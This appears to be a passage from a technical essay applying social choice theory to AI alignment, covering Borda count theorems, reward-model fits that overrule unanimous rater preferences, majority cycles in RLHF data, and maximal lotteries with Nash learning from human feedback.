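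Maskin therefore weakens IIA. His *modified IIA* requires the same collective ranking of x and y in two profiles only if each person ranks x and y the same way in both and also places the same number of alternatives between them. This allows the reversal in the second row of the table but still forbids the vote splitting that many people want IIA to prevent. In his example, based on the Republican primaries of 2016, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality voting elects Trump, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win. Nobody ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump in either case, so modified IIA requires Kasich and Trump to finish in the same order both times.

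Maskin proves that only the Borda count satisfies modified IIA together with six other conditions.

- *Unrestricted domain*, for individual rankings without ties.
- *Anonymity.* If people exchange rankings with one another, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality.* If two alternatives trade places in everyone's ranking, they trade places in the result. This is weaker than the condition of the same name in the single-profile theorems, which the Borda count violates.
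- *Positive responsiveness.* If some people move x up relative to y and nobody moves it down, x does not fall relative to y in the result, and any tie between them breaks in favour of x.
- *Ranking consistency.* If separate groups each arrive at the same collective ranking, without ties, the alternative at the top of it is also top for all the groups combined.
- *Continuity.* If x ranks at least as high as y in a series of profiles that get closer and closer to some limit, it also does so at the limit.

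Unanimity and non-dictatorship follow from these conditions.

The fasting raters illustrate part of the proof. If the groups that rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B are equal in size, all three alternatives must tie, because anonymity and neutrality would turn any strict preference into a cycle, as in Condorcet's case. When the groups are unequal, the ranking of A and B depends only on the size of the group that ranks B, C, A, because the other two groups both put A directly above B and modified IIA treats them alike. A and B tie when that group is a third of the raters. It is 45%, so B comes above A by positive responsiveness. By the same reasoning, B comes above C because only 25% rank C, A, B, and C comes above A because only 30% rank A, B, C. The ranking must be B, C, A, which is also the Borda ranking.

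Maskin assumes infinitely many voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the theorem to finitely many voters by requiring, in place of continuity, that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the result too much. The theorem fails without ranking consistency. Maskin gives a counterexample due to the mathematician Gabriel Gendler, who studies rules like it in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024).

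The theorem supports using the Borda count but does not require it. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken IIA in a different way and, with five other axioms, arrive at a different method. The Borda count can also reject a majority's first choice. In another of Maskin's examples, 55% of voters rank y, x, z and 45% rank x, z, y, and the Borda count puts x ahead of y.

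### Who draws up the list of futures

If everyone's idealized ordering were known in full, designers wouldn't need to fit a Bradley–Terry model. They could apply whatever rule they liked, and the Borda count would be a deliberate choice. But the derivation doesn't depend on how wise the people are, so the theorem would still apply if an AI system estimated idealized values by asking simulated reflective people to compare futures in pairs and then fitted one score to each future.

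The sensitivity to near-copies also remains, even with perfect orderings. Let A, B and C be three possible futures, ranked by idealized people as in the original profile. Suppose that the system's description of the world distinguishes three versions of A that differ only in the colour of the street lamps, and that people are evenly divided about the colour. C then wins, as in the last row of the table, whereas B would have won if the system had ignored the colour.

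The weighted loss would help with the lamps, but it requires a distance between futures, and reflective people may disagree about distances too. Two futures that differ only in their number of wild animals might seem nearly identical to one person and very different to another. Perfect orderings can also break the assumption behind the robustness theorem. Noisy raters choose between C and a near-copy almost at random, whereas idealized people might all see that C is very slightly better. If C shares its third of the weight equally with two such copies, its weighted score is 0.59 against 0.57 for B, so the copies still change the winner.

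Maskin's inference has a similar weakness. Three futures ranked between B and A are evidence of a large gap if they are random, but not if they are versions of the same future. Maskin would reply that someone choosing the rule in advance cannot yet tell the alternatives apart. But the designers of an AI system know that any detailed list of futures will contain many near-copies.

Other rules are less affected by copies. Ranked pairs, which settles the largest majorities first, ranks B first in the original profile and in both cases with copies. But for this profile, the winner still depends on which alternatives are listed under any rule that follows the majority when there are only two. Whichever of A, B and C wins, a majority prefers one of the others to it, and that one would win if the third were removed. Designers could try to list every possible future, but they would still have to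 decide whether to include futures that no AI system could bring about.

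## Reward models that overrule a unanimous preference

A Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda count only if the developer can give every response any score. Such a fit respects unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. A real reward model's scores can't be set this freely, because the model also has to score responses that no rater has seen. It computes every score from features of the response, using one shared set of parameters, so adjusting a parameter to correct one score changes the others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model fitted in this way can rank one response above another that every rater prefers.

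Raters rarely agree perfectly, but Halpern and colleagues argue that the result still matters because unanimity is the strongest signal of consensus raters can give, and every standard voting rule follows a unanimous preference.

### Responses as points and raters as directions

Ge and colleagues represent each response as a list of numbers called a feature vector. In practice, a developer can get these numbers from a language model by removing its final layer. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. Geometrically, each response is a point, the weights define a direction, and the reward ranks the points by how far they lie along that direction. Scaling up all the weights by the same factor widens the gaps between rewards without changing the ranking.

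A reward of this kind cannot produce every ranking. If three responses lie on a straight line, it can rank them only in order along the line or in reverse. A ranking is *feasible* if some set of weights produces it without ties. Ge and colleagues assume that each rater has their own weights, unknown to the developer, so each rater's ranking is feasible. They use the term *linear social choice* for the problem of combining feasible rankings into a collective ranking that is also feasible.

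The paper examines two conditions, unanimity and *pairwise majority consistency*. The second requires that if the majority verdicts on all the pairs form a feasible ranking, the rule returns that ranking. The Borda count fails this condition even when scores are unrestricted, since it can reject a majority's first choice. The failure of unanimity arises only when scores are restricted.

Their main theorem covers rules that choose weights by minimizing a total loss. For each rater and pair of responses, the loss depends on a gap, which is the score of the response the rater likes less minus the score of the one they like more. The loss function must be convex, so its slope never falls as the gap grows. It must also either never decrease or be strictly convex, and some gap must give a lower loss than a gap of zero. The Bradley–Terry loss and most of the usual alternatives meet these requirements.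 For every such loss, Ge and colleagues construct a case in which the minimizing weights violate both conditions.

### Three raters and six responses

Here is their construction with numbers and a story filled in. Suppose a response has two features, detail and courtesy, both measured relative to response F, so F is at (0, 0). Response D is at (2, 1) and response E is at (1, 1). Two raters like both features but care four times as much about courtesy, so their weights are (1, 4) and they rank the responses D, E, F. A third rater wants less detail and is indifferent to courtesy, so that rater's weights are (−1, 0) and the ranking is F, E, D.

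The vote on each of the three pairs is two to one. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.94 for D, 0.47 for E and 0 for F. They are equally spaced because the votes place E exactly halfway between D and F. Detail alone can produce this spacing, since its values are 2, 1 and 0, and rankings do not record the reasons for preferences. The fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.47 and courtesy a weight of zero, although the majority cares mostly about courtesy.

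We now add a slightly altered copy of each response. D′ and E′ have a little less detail than the originals. F′ has a little less detail than F and is slightly more courteous, so all three raters prefer it to F.

| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Score for each of the two raters | Score for the third rater | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| D′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
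| E | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| E′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The copies repeat each original comparison about four times over. They also add three comparisons between a response and its own copy, but these have little effect on the fit because the score gap is tiny whatever the weights are. The weights move only to about 0.42 for detail and 0.09 for courtesy. F′ loses more reward for its missing detail than it gains for its courtesy, so it ends up below F, although all three raters prefer F′ to F. The fit also violates pairwise majority consistency, since the majority's ranking (D, D′, E, E′, F′, F) is feasible and the fit returned a different one.

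The general proof works the same way. If the copies coincide with the originals, the total loss is four times the original loss plus a constant, so the same weights are best. Moving the copies a small enough distance changes the best weights by an arbitrarily small amount. But the raters' ranking of F′ against F depends only on the direction in which F′ has moved, so they remain unanimous however small the move. The fit would overrule a 99% majority for the same reason.

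Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that the published proof contains an incorrect set of weights, which can be corrected without affecting the theorem. They don't specify the weights, but they probably mean (1, 1), which Ge and colleagues give to the larger group. With those weights, F′ would score −0.05 in the example above, so the larger group would prefer F and the preference for F′ would not be unanimous. Weights that favour courtesy strongly enough, such as (1, 4), produce the intended ranking.

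F and F′ are nearly identical, but the reward model makes the same mistake with larger differences in the same direction. A response at (−1, 0.5) is ten times as far from F as F′ is. All three raters prefer it to F by a wide margin, yet its fitted reward is −0.38. If the starting model gives this response and F equally often, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model again has a weight of 0.1, an ideally trained model gives F more than 40 times as often.

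### How disputes elsewhere override agreement

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) simplify the construction to four responses by copying only one of the three, and explain why it works. If the raters agreed about everything, the developer could push the loss towards zero by scaling up any rater's weights, and only weights that rank every pair correctly can do that. Disagreement prevents this because widening the gap between D and F reduces the loss for the two raters who prefer D but increases it for the third, and beyond some point the increase exceeds the reduction. The disputed comparisons therefore limit how large the weights can be.

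Hollender and Kraiczy compare this limit to a finite budget. The fit has a limited amount of score difference to distribute, and it reduces the total loss most by giving that difference to comparisons that are common or that involve large differences in features. F and F′ are not compared often, and their features do not differ much.

They show that a limit on the size of the fitted weights can cause the problem even without disagreement. In their example, a single rater has weights (ε, 1) for a small positive ε, and the developer requires the fitted weights to have a total length of 1. One response is at (1, 0), another is at (0, 0), and a third is very close to the second, at (−δ, δ). The rater prefers the third response to the second. But two of the three comparisons involve the distant first response, and widening both of those gaps means putting nearly all the weight on the first feature.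 This places the third response below the second, reversing the only rater's preference.

### Rules that use only majority verdicts

If minority votes restrict the weights, a developer might try ignoring those votes. Ge and colleagues consider a loss that penalizes a reward model only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. This guarantees pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity, and no other linear rule that uses only the direction of the majority on each pair guarantees unanimity either. This is surprising because, outside the linear setting, the Copeland rule uses only this information and always respects unanimity.

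The proof uses nine responses with four features. Eight of them have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth, the compromise, has a value of 1/5 on all four features. Each of five raters ranks one of the four positive responses first, the compromise second, and the negative responses last. No more than two raters rank the same response first, so the compromise beats every other response by a majority.

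However, no set of weights can rank the compromise first. Its score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four fifths of the largest absolute value among them. One of the other eight responses always has a score equal to that largest absolute value, so it ranks above the compromise.

Suppose the rule picks one of the positive responses. Ge and colleagues give a set of five rankings that produces the same majority verdicts but in which no rater puts that response first. The compromise is second in every ranking, so all five raters prefer it to the response that the rule placed above it. Ge and colleagues give such a set for each positive response, and any of these sets works if the rule picks a negative one. A rule that uses only the majority verdicts gives the same result for every set, so it overrules a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

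### Leximax Copeland subject to unanimity

A linear rule can satisfy both conditions if it also uses the unanimous comparisons. Ge and colleagues' rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the ranking from the top down.

1. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of majorities that it wins.
2. List the pairs on which all the raters agree, and exclude every ranking that reverses any of them. At least one feasible ranking always remains, because each rater's own ranking is feasible and respects all the unanimous comparisons.
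3. Find the responses that could come first in some remaining feasible ranking, and put the one with the highest Copeland score in first place.
4. With that place fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue to the bottom.

Linear programming can quickly check whether a response can take a given place by testing whether any weights satisfy a list of inequalities. For the six responses in the table, the Copeland scores are 5 for D, 4 for D′, 3 for E, 2 for E′, 1 for F′ and 0 for F. That order is feasible, so the rule returns it, with F′ above F.

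The Copeland-based rule also puts first any response that a majority of raters rank first, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking cannot make it lose. But if two groups of raters each produce the same collective ranking, combining the groups can produce a different one. Ge and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule avoids this inconsistency when limited to feasible rankings, but it then violates unanimity, and excluding the rankings that violate unanimity brings the inconsistency back. When every ranking is feasible, the Copeland-based rule is the ordinary Copeland rule, which violates IIA, so it doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem either.

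Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and do not claim that the rule outperforms existing methods. The rule does not need complete rankings, since a developer can estimate the majority verdicts and unanimous pairs from a sample. Nasipuri and colleagues object that it does require each rater's ranking to be feasible. With many responses and few features, only a small fraction of the possible rankings are feasible, and real raters may have infeasible ones. If they do, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous comparisons, and the rule would then be unable to choose even which response to rank first.

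### Larger models and evenly spread comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the problem can persist when the raters are linear but the reward model is a more flexible polynomial. A polynomial reward can include products of features, with repeats allowed, and its degree is the largest number of factors in any product. For every fixed degree k, they construct a case with three raters and k(k + 1) + 2 responses (four for degree 1, 112 for degree 10) in which the best-fitting polynomial violates both conditions. They place the disputed responses so that only one polynomial of that degree gives them all their ideal scores, and near the agreed pair this polynomial slopes against the raters' shared preference.

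They also prove that unanimity can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, given a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, which today's language models use.

These proofs fix the model first and then choose the responses. If the list of responses is fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give them any scores, and unanimity holds for those responses. A larger model therefore violates unanimity only on a more elaborate set of responses, but such a set exists for every fixed model size.

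Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with changing the data. In the linear model, a rater's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between them, while the length of the difference affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. They prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, the fitted weights respect unanimity for every possible pair, including pairs that are not in the data. (At least two raters must have different directions, and the loss must meet mild conditions, which the Bradley–Terry loss does.)

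With such data, each rater's loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and on how closely their direction matches the rater's. If the fitted weights reverse a comparison on which everyone agrees, turning them towards the agreed direction without changing their size can bring them closer to every rater's direction at once. This reduces every rater's loss, so the original weights cannot have been the best.

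A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Both requirements matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail when the directions are evenly spread but the lengths vary. Evenness also depends on the units of measurement. If the developer doubles the scale for courtesy, directions that were evenly spread bunch together. The remedy for near-copies similarly depended on a choice of distance.

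Pairwise majority consistency still fails with even data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If two groups have different directions, the condition requires the reward to follow the larger group completely and to switch to the other group's direction once that group passes 50%. A developer might well prefer a direction in between.

### How far real preferences are from linear

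Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and measure how much correction a linear reward needs to satisfy the conditions. They add an individual correction, called slack, to each response's linear score. A linear program then finds the weights and corrections with the smallest total slack that rank every unanimous pair correctly by at least a set margin. It does the same for the majority verdicts, after discarding some if they form a cycle. If the total slack is zero, a linear reward can satisfy these comparisons without corrections.

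Slack doesn't help with responses outside the list, because nobody has computed a correction for them. The researchers therefore designed a second program that also penalizes the linear part for each comparison that it fails, without slack, to get right by the margin. They propose to deploy this linear part.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the new method on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The sample had 500 questions and 2,000 statements, each described by 768 features. An ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 17.51% of the unanimous and majority verdicts, against 1.39% for the new method. This is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92% in relative terms, though they call it a 16.12% reduction. For unanimous verdicts alone, the rate fell from 2.24% to 0.44%.

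The 2.24% is evidence that fitted rewards occasionally overrule unanimous groups outside specially built examples. The comparison between methods does not show which reward would do better on new questions, because it counts violations among the same verdicts that the researchers used for fitting, and the new method targets those violations directly.

Adding features would also make a reward more flexible. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the avoidable part of the loss into two components. *Embedding loss* arises when the features cannot distinguish responses that raters treat differently, so these responses must share a score. *Agreement cost* arises when the features do distinguish them but no set of scores could reproduce the votes, for instance because the votes form a majority cycle. Richer features reduce the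 embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing conflicts that the coarser features had hidden.

In experiments with synthetic data and with people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues found that the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. If the richer features keep every distinction that the coarser ones make, a reward model can assign the same rewards as before and do just as well, so the higher totals with more features must come from something other than the features themselves, such as imperfect fitting. The division is still useful because it separates errors that a better model could remove from conflicts that it could not.

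### Written principles and idealized values

Ge and colleagues' result holds even with better inputs, because the theorem already assumes that the developer has everyone's complete, noise-free ranking. If the three raters in the example were idealized people and the six responses were possible futures, the same fit would still rank F above F′.

But the theorem limits how a model can store and fit a collective ranking, and does not show that such a ranking is impossible. Designers who knew every person's full idealized ordering could apply a voting rule directly. If they also knew the weights behind each ordering, they could average the weights. When every person's weights put F′ above F, so does any average that gives each person a positive share. In the example, the plain average of the three raters' weights is about (0.33, 2.67), which scores F′ at 0.1 and F at 0. The loss-based fit goes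 wrong because it has to estimate the weights from rankings.

An AI system would probably still need something like a reward model, because it could not list every future its actions might cause. It would have to learn from the futures that idealized people had ranked and generalize to the rest. Reflection would help if it settled most disputes, since fewer disputed comparisons would compete with the agreed ones. But a few lasting disputes would be enough to bring the problem back, and the example needs only two opposed points of view.

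Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles as voters. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a written list of principles guides the choice between two responses. Each principle can be treated as a voter that ranks responses by a quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Overruling a unanimous vote then means giving a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more realistic here than among raters, because a few principles will agree far more often than a large group of raters. Their model assumes that each principle corresponds to a direction in the feature space. Some research on language models supports this for some concepts, but Hollender and Kraiczy call the assumption a simplification.

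The same problem can arise for a single idealized person with several values. If an AI system fitted one score to that person's separate judgements about freedom, knowledge and happiness, it could rank one future above another that the person judged better on all three.

This failure is particularly bad for a proposal like Yudkowsky's, which relies on the points where people's wishes agree, because a loss-based fit can get the agreed comparisons wrong to fit the disputed ones better. Designers could guard against this by making the agreed comparisons fixed constraints on the fit, a step borrowed from the Copeland-based rule. This protects only the comparisons included as constraints, and only if the features can express what people agree about.

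## Majority cycles and the limits of a single reward score

Even a reward model with no limits on its scores cannot reproduce the fasting raters' majority verdicts. A beats B and B beats C, so A must score higher than B, and B higher than C. A must then score higher than C, but C beats A by 70% to 30%. Any set of scores therefore contradicts at least one of the three majorities.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair of responses ties, some reward model can capture people's preferences if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. A reward model captures the preferences if it gives response y a higher score than y′ whenever more than half of people prefer y to y′. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so this requirement is much weaker than that of the Bradley–Terry model, which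 must also predict the vote shares.

The argument about A, B and C proves one half of this. For the other half, majorities without ties or cycles form a ranking, so the developer can score each response by the number of other responses it beats. Checking for cycles of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains three responses that form one. If the third response in a longer cycle beats the first, the first three form a cycle. If the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step always ends in a cycle of three.

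Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods such as RLHF cannot fully align a model with cyclic preferences. This is true if full alignment means agreeing with every majority, but no ranking can do that, whatever method produces it. For the fasting raters, the ranking B, C, A contradicts only the narrowest majority. A cycle is also harmless if it occurs among responses that the model would never give. For a single choice, it matters more whether there is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other response by a majority. If there is none, and no pair ties, the top responses must form a cycle.

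### Small panels and many responses

To estimate how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues assume that raters draw their rankings at random. In the simplest model, which social choice theorists call *impartial culture*, every ranking is equally likely and each rater draws independently. With n responses and m raters, both at least three, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on neither n nor m. The probability of avoiding a cycle therefore falls exponentially as responses multiply.

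Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or 1 in 18, produce a majority cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, and under impartial culture, cycles in different trios are independent. The probability that none of the ten trios has a cycle is therefore (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%. With 300 responses, split into 100 trios, it is 0.3%. The probability of no cycle at all is even lower, because a cycle can also link responses from different trios.

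Impartial culture assumes that people as a group have no tendency to prefer any response to any other, which is rarely true. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a similar bound for the *Luce model*, in which each response has a positive weight λ. A rater ranks the responses by picking a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The bound has the same form if all the weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, but c₁ and c₂ depend on those numbers and on m.

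Under the Luce model, a rater ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of λ as the score. In the population from which the raters come, majorities therefore favor the response with the greater weight λ and never form a cycle. Cycles appear because a small panel is a poor sample of that population. If three responses have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of a cycle is 1 in 30 with three raters but below 1 in 1,000 with 101. The theorem fixes the size of the panel and lets the number of responses, m, grow. If m is fixed instead and the weights differ, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as the panel grows.

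Impartial culture is the exception because all the weights are equal, so chance decides every majority however many people vote. For three responses, the probability of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three raters to about 8.8% with a very large odd number of raters. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that it rises further if every pairwise vote is nearly tied. In the extreme case, each majority is like a fair coin toss, and two of the eight equally likely results for three responses are cycles, so the probability is 25%. If instead every division of the population among the six strict rankings of three responses is equally likely, the probability is 1/16 (6.25%), according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), and Liu and colleagues get about 6% by simulation.

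They also find that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. Under the Luce model with bounded weights, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three raters, and the rate approaches 1/n for larger panels. This happens even when one response is a clear favourite, because with enough rivals, one of them will probably beat it in two of the three votes by luck. The result also holds when a minority of the raters have arbitrary, even coordinated, preferences, so long as more than half still draw independently from the model.

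These results fit RLHF fairly well, because a developer may have only a few raters for a prompt to which a language model could give any number of responses. But they mostly describe sampling error, which a developer can reduce by collecting more votes. The fasting raters' cycle arises instead because three blocs want different things, so a panel a thousand times larger with the same proportions would produce the same cycle. The assumption that raters draw independently from one set of weights leaves out such blocs.

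### Cycles in elections and polls

Large elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026), the authors count them in four collections of ranked ballots.

| Collection | Number of contests | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-choice elections in the United States | 538 | 99.63% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.69% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
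| Polls on a free voting website | 22,309 | 73.62% |

The elections and the polls differ in the direction that the random models predict. The American elections had an average of five candidates and about 70,000 voters, while the polls with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and 33 ballots. With so few ballots, many polls may lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie, so the 26% without one may not all have cycles. A contest with a Condorcet winner can also contain a cycle among the other options, which the table does not count.

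*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) lets us separate ties from cycles. Of the elections in its collection, which include sports results and city rankings, 86% have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that ties with some rivals but loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so there must be a cycle. Among the city rankings, that share is 35%.

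Both American elections without a Condorcet winner had a cycle with at least one very close majority. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election with roughly 10,000 voters, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

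Voters in real elections agree far more than impartial culture assumes, and they choose among few candidates. People judging a chatbot's responses may agree less and have many more options, so the 99% figures are weak evidence about RLHF. Small polls with many options are a closer comparison, though many cycles among a language model's responses would involve reworded versions of the same answer and would hardly matter.

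### Maximal lotteries

Instead of giving everyone the same response, a language model can pick from several at random, with a set probability for each. A *maximal lottery* sets these probabilities so that no other response or lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. The margin of one response over another is the share of raters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A's margin over B is 0.10, B's over C is 0.50, and C's over A is 0.40.

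To match or beat B on average, a lottery must draw A at least five times as often as C, because A beats B by 0.10 and C loses to B by 0.50. To match or beat A, it must draw C at least a quarter as often as B. The only lottery that meets both conditions and also matches or beats C gives A 50%, B 40% and C 10%.

| Rival | Margin when the lottery draws A (50%) | Margin when it draws B (40%) | Margin when it draws C (10%) | Average margin |
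|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| C | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Each response gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The result can look odd because A is the most likely response even though it has the lowest Borda score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) proposes replacing standard RLHF with maximal lotteries. A developer can compute a maximal lottery from pairwise comparisons alone, using linear programming. It always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists, and it is robust to the near-copies that distort a Borda count. If raters divide evenly among three versions of A, the versions share A's 50% and the probabilities of B and C stay the same. If everyone slightly prefers C to its copies, the copies get zero probability.

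### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, introduced by Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, approximates the solution by training, because a prompt has too many possible responses to list them all and solve the linear program directly. Instead of fitting one score per response, the developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Two language models then play a game in which each is trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing how often it gives each response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery when training omits the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

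*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that one model can play both sides. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, two players that start out identical and learn by the same method stay identical. In practice, the developer samples several responses from the model, has the preference model compare every pair, and rewards each response by the share of comparisons it wins.

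Suppose the chatbot starts by nearly always giving B. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B, so training shifts the chatbot towards A. C then does well against A, and B does well against C, so the chatbot may keep moving around the cycle. Swamy and colleagues prove that its average behaviour over all of training approaches the maximal lottery, provided the learning method eventually does about as well as the best fixed strategy. In simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, their method consistently found the right mixture, while training on a reward model always ended with a single fixed behaviour.

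Nash learning protects minorities only weakly. Liu and colleagues present it as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it gives several responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner. But if 51% of people want one response and 49% want another, the maximal lottery always gives the majority's choice. A minority gets a share only when the majorities form a cycle, and that share need not match its size. In the fasting example, the 25% who rank C first get it 10% of the time, while the 30% who rank A first get it half the time. The pairwise calibrated rewards described earlier are better suited to representing minorities in proportion to their numbers.

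### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives a deeper argument for maximal lotteries. In its framework, people have preferences over lotteries as well as over alternatives. A rule combines these into a collective preference over lotteries, which must satisfy certain continuity, convexity and symmetry conditions but need not be transitive. Unanimity applies to lotteries, and IIA requires that the collective preferences among lotteries over a subset of the alternatives depend only on people's preferences among those lotteries. Anonymity replaces non-dictatorship.

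Brandl and Brandt show that, with at least four alternatives and a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences, these conditions are compatible only if everyone compares lotteries in a particular way. Each person must prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when, with one draw from each, p is more likely than q to produce the alternative they like better. With at least five alternatives, only one rule meets all the conditions. It adds up the pairwise margins, and its most preferred lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

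This rule is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it does not meet the social ordering condition. The fasting raters' group preferences among A, B and C still form a cycle, but the rule provides a best lottery. The rule also satisfies IIA in a limited sense. Removing C changes the best lottery from 50% A and 40% B to A with certainty, which IIA permits because the group's preference between A and B has not changed. The lottery is sure to stay the same only if the removed alternative had zero probability in it.

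Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that only maximal lotteries satisfy Arrow's main requirements for lotteries, but they leave out its restriction on individual preferences, which excludes most people who maximize expected utility. Brandl and Brandt show that such people meet the restriction only if they divide the alternatives into good and bad and care about no other differences. For them, maximal lotteries reduce to approval voting, which ranks alternatives by how many people consider them good.

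When people don't have the preferences that the theorem requires, the maximal lottery can give a result that they all like less than an available alternative. Suppose the chatbot could also give a vague response, D, which every group ranks second but considers only slightly better than its third choice. Each group values its four responses, from best to worst, at 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. D beats A, B and C by majorities of 70%, 55% and 75%, so the maximal lottery always gives D. Yet a lottery that draws A, B and C equally often has an expected value of about 0.37 for every group, against 0.2 for D. If everyone maximizes expected utility, they all prefer this even lottery to D. Someone with the preferences that the theorem requires would choose D, because it is better than the even lottery's result two times out of three.

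Preferences of the required kind can also be cyclic for a single person. For example, someone might rank a, b, c and d from best to worst and have to choose among c for certain, a 40% chance of a (otherwise d), and a 60% chance of b (otherwise d). Choosing c gives a better result than the first gamble 60% of the time. The first gamble gives a better result than the second 40% of the time and a worse one 36% of the time. The second gamble gives a better result than c 60% of the time. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people show this pattern, and they argue that rationality does not require transitivity. Still, a person who learned more and thought longer would probably also want to consider how much better or worse each result was, not just how often it was better. If so, the theorem does not carry over to idealized values. Designers could still compute a maximal lottery from idealized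 orderings, and Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible welfare guarantee. But designers could not claim that Arrow's conditions require a maximal lottery.

### Cycles and lotteries among idealized people

The result about reward scores does carry over, since one score per future cannot match a majority cycle, however wise the people are.

Whether reflection makes majority cycles rarer depends entirely on which orderings people would hold after it. The theorem of Liu and colleagues gives little guidance on this. If eight billion idealized people drew their orderings independently from a Luce model, chance could reverse a majority only between futures with almost equal weights, and a cycle among those would matter little. But idealized people might not be independent, especially if they had "grown up farther together" as Yudkowsky imagined. If they settled into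 three equal blocs, each with one shared ordering, majority votes would come out as they would among three people. With so many possible futures to rank, a cycle could then be likely.

If the top options formed a cycle, an AI system that had to choose one future could pick it by lottery. A lottery is well justified in Condorcet's case of three equal groups, because choosing any one future directly would favour one group for no reason. It is harder to justify when the groups are unequal. For the original profile, designers could choose B because its only defeat is the narrowest, and nobody would have to accept a 10% chance of C.

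After a lottery picks a future, a majority of people would rather have had another, whichever one it picked. *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) describes an election with six voters and six candidates in which, whoever wins, five voters prefer some other candidate to the winner. When a choice recurs, people who dislike one result can expect a better one later. The maximal lottery for the Oakland school board would have given Hutchinson a 62% chance, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%, and voters unhappy with the draw could have tried again at the next election. If the choice were permanent, they couldn't try again and would have to be content with having had a fair chance.

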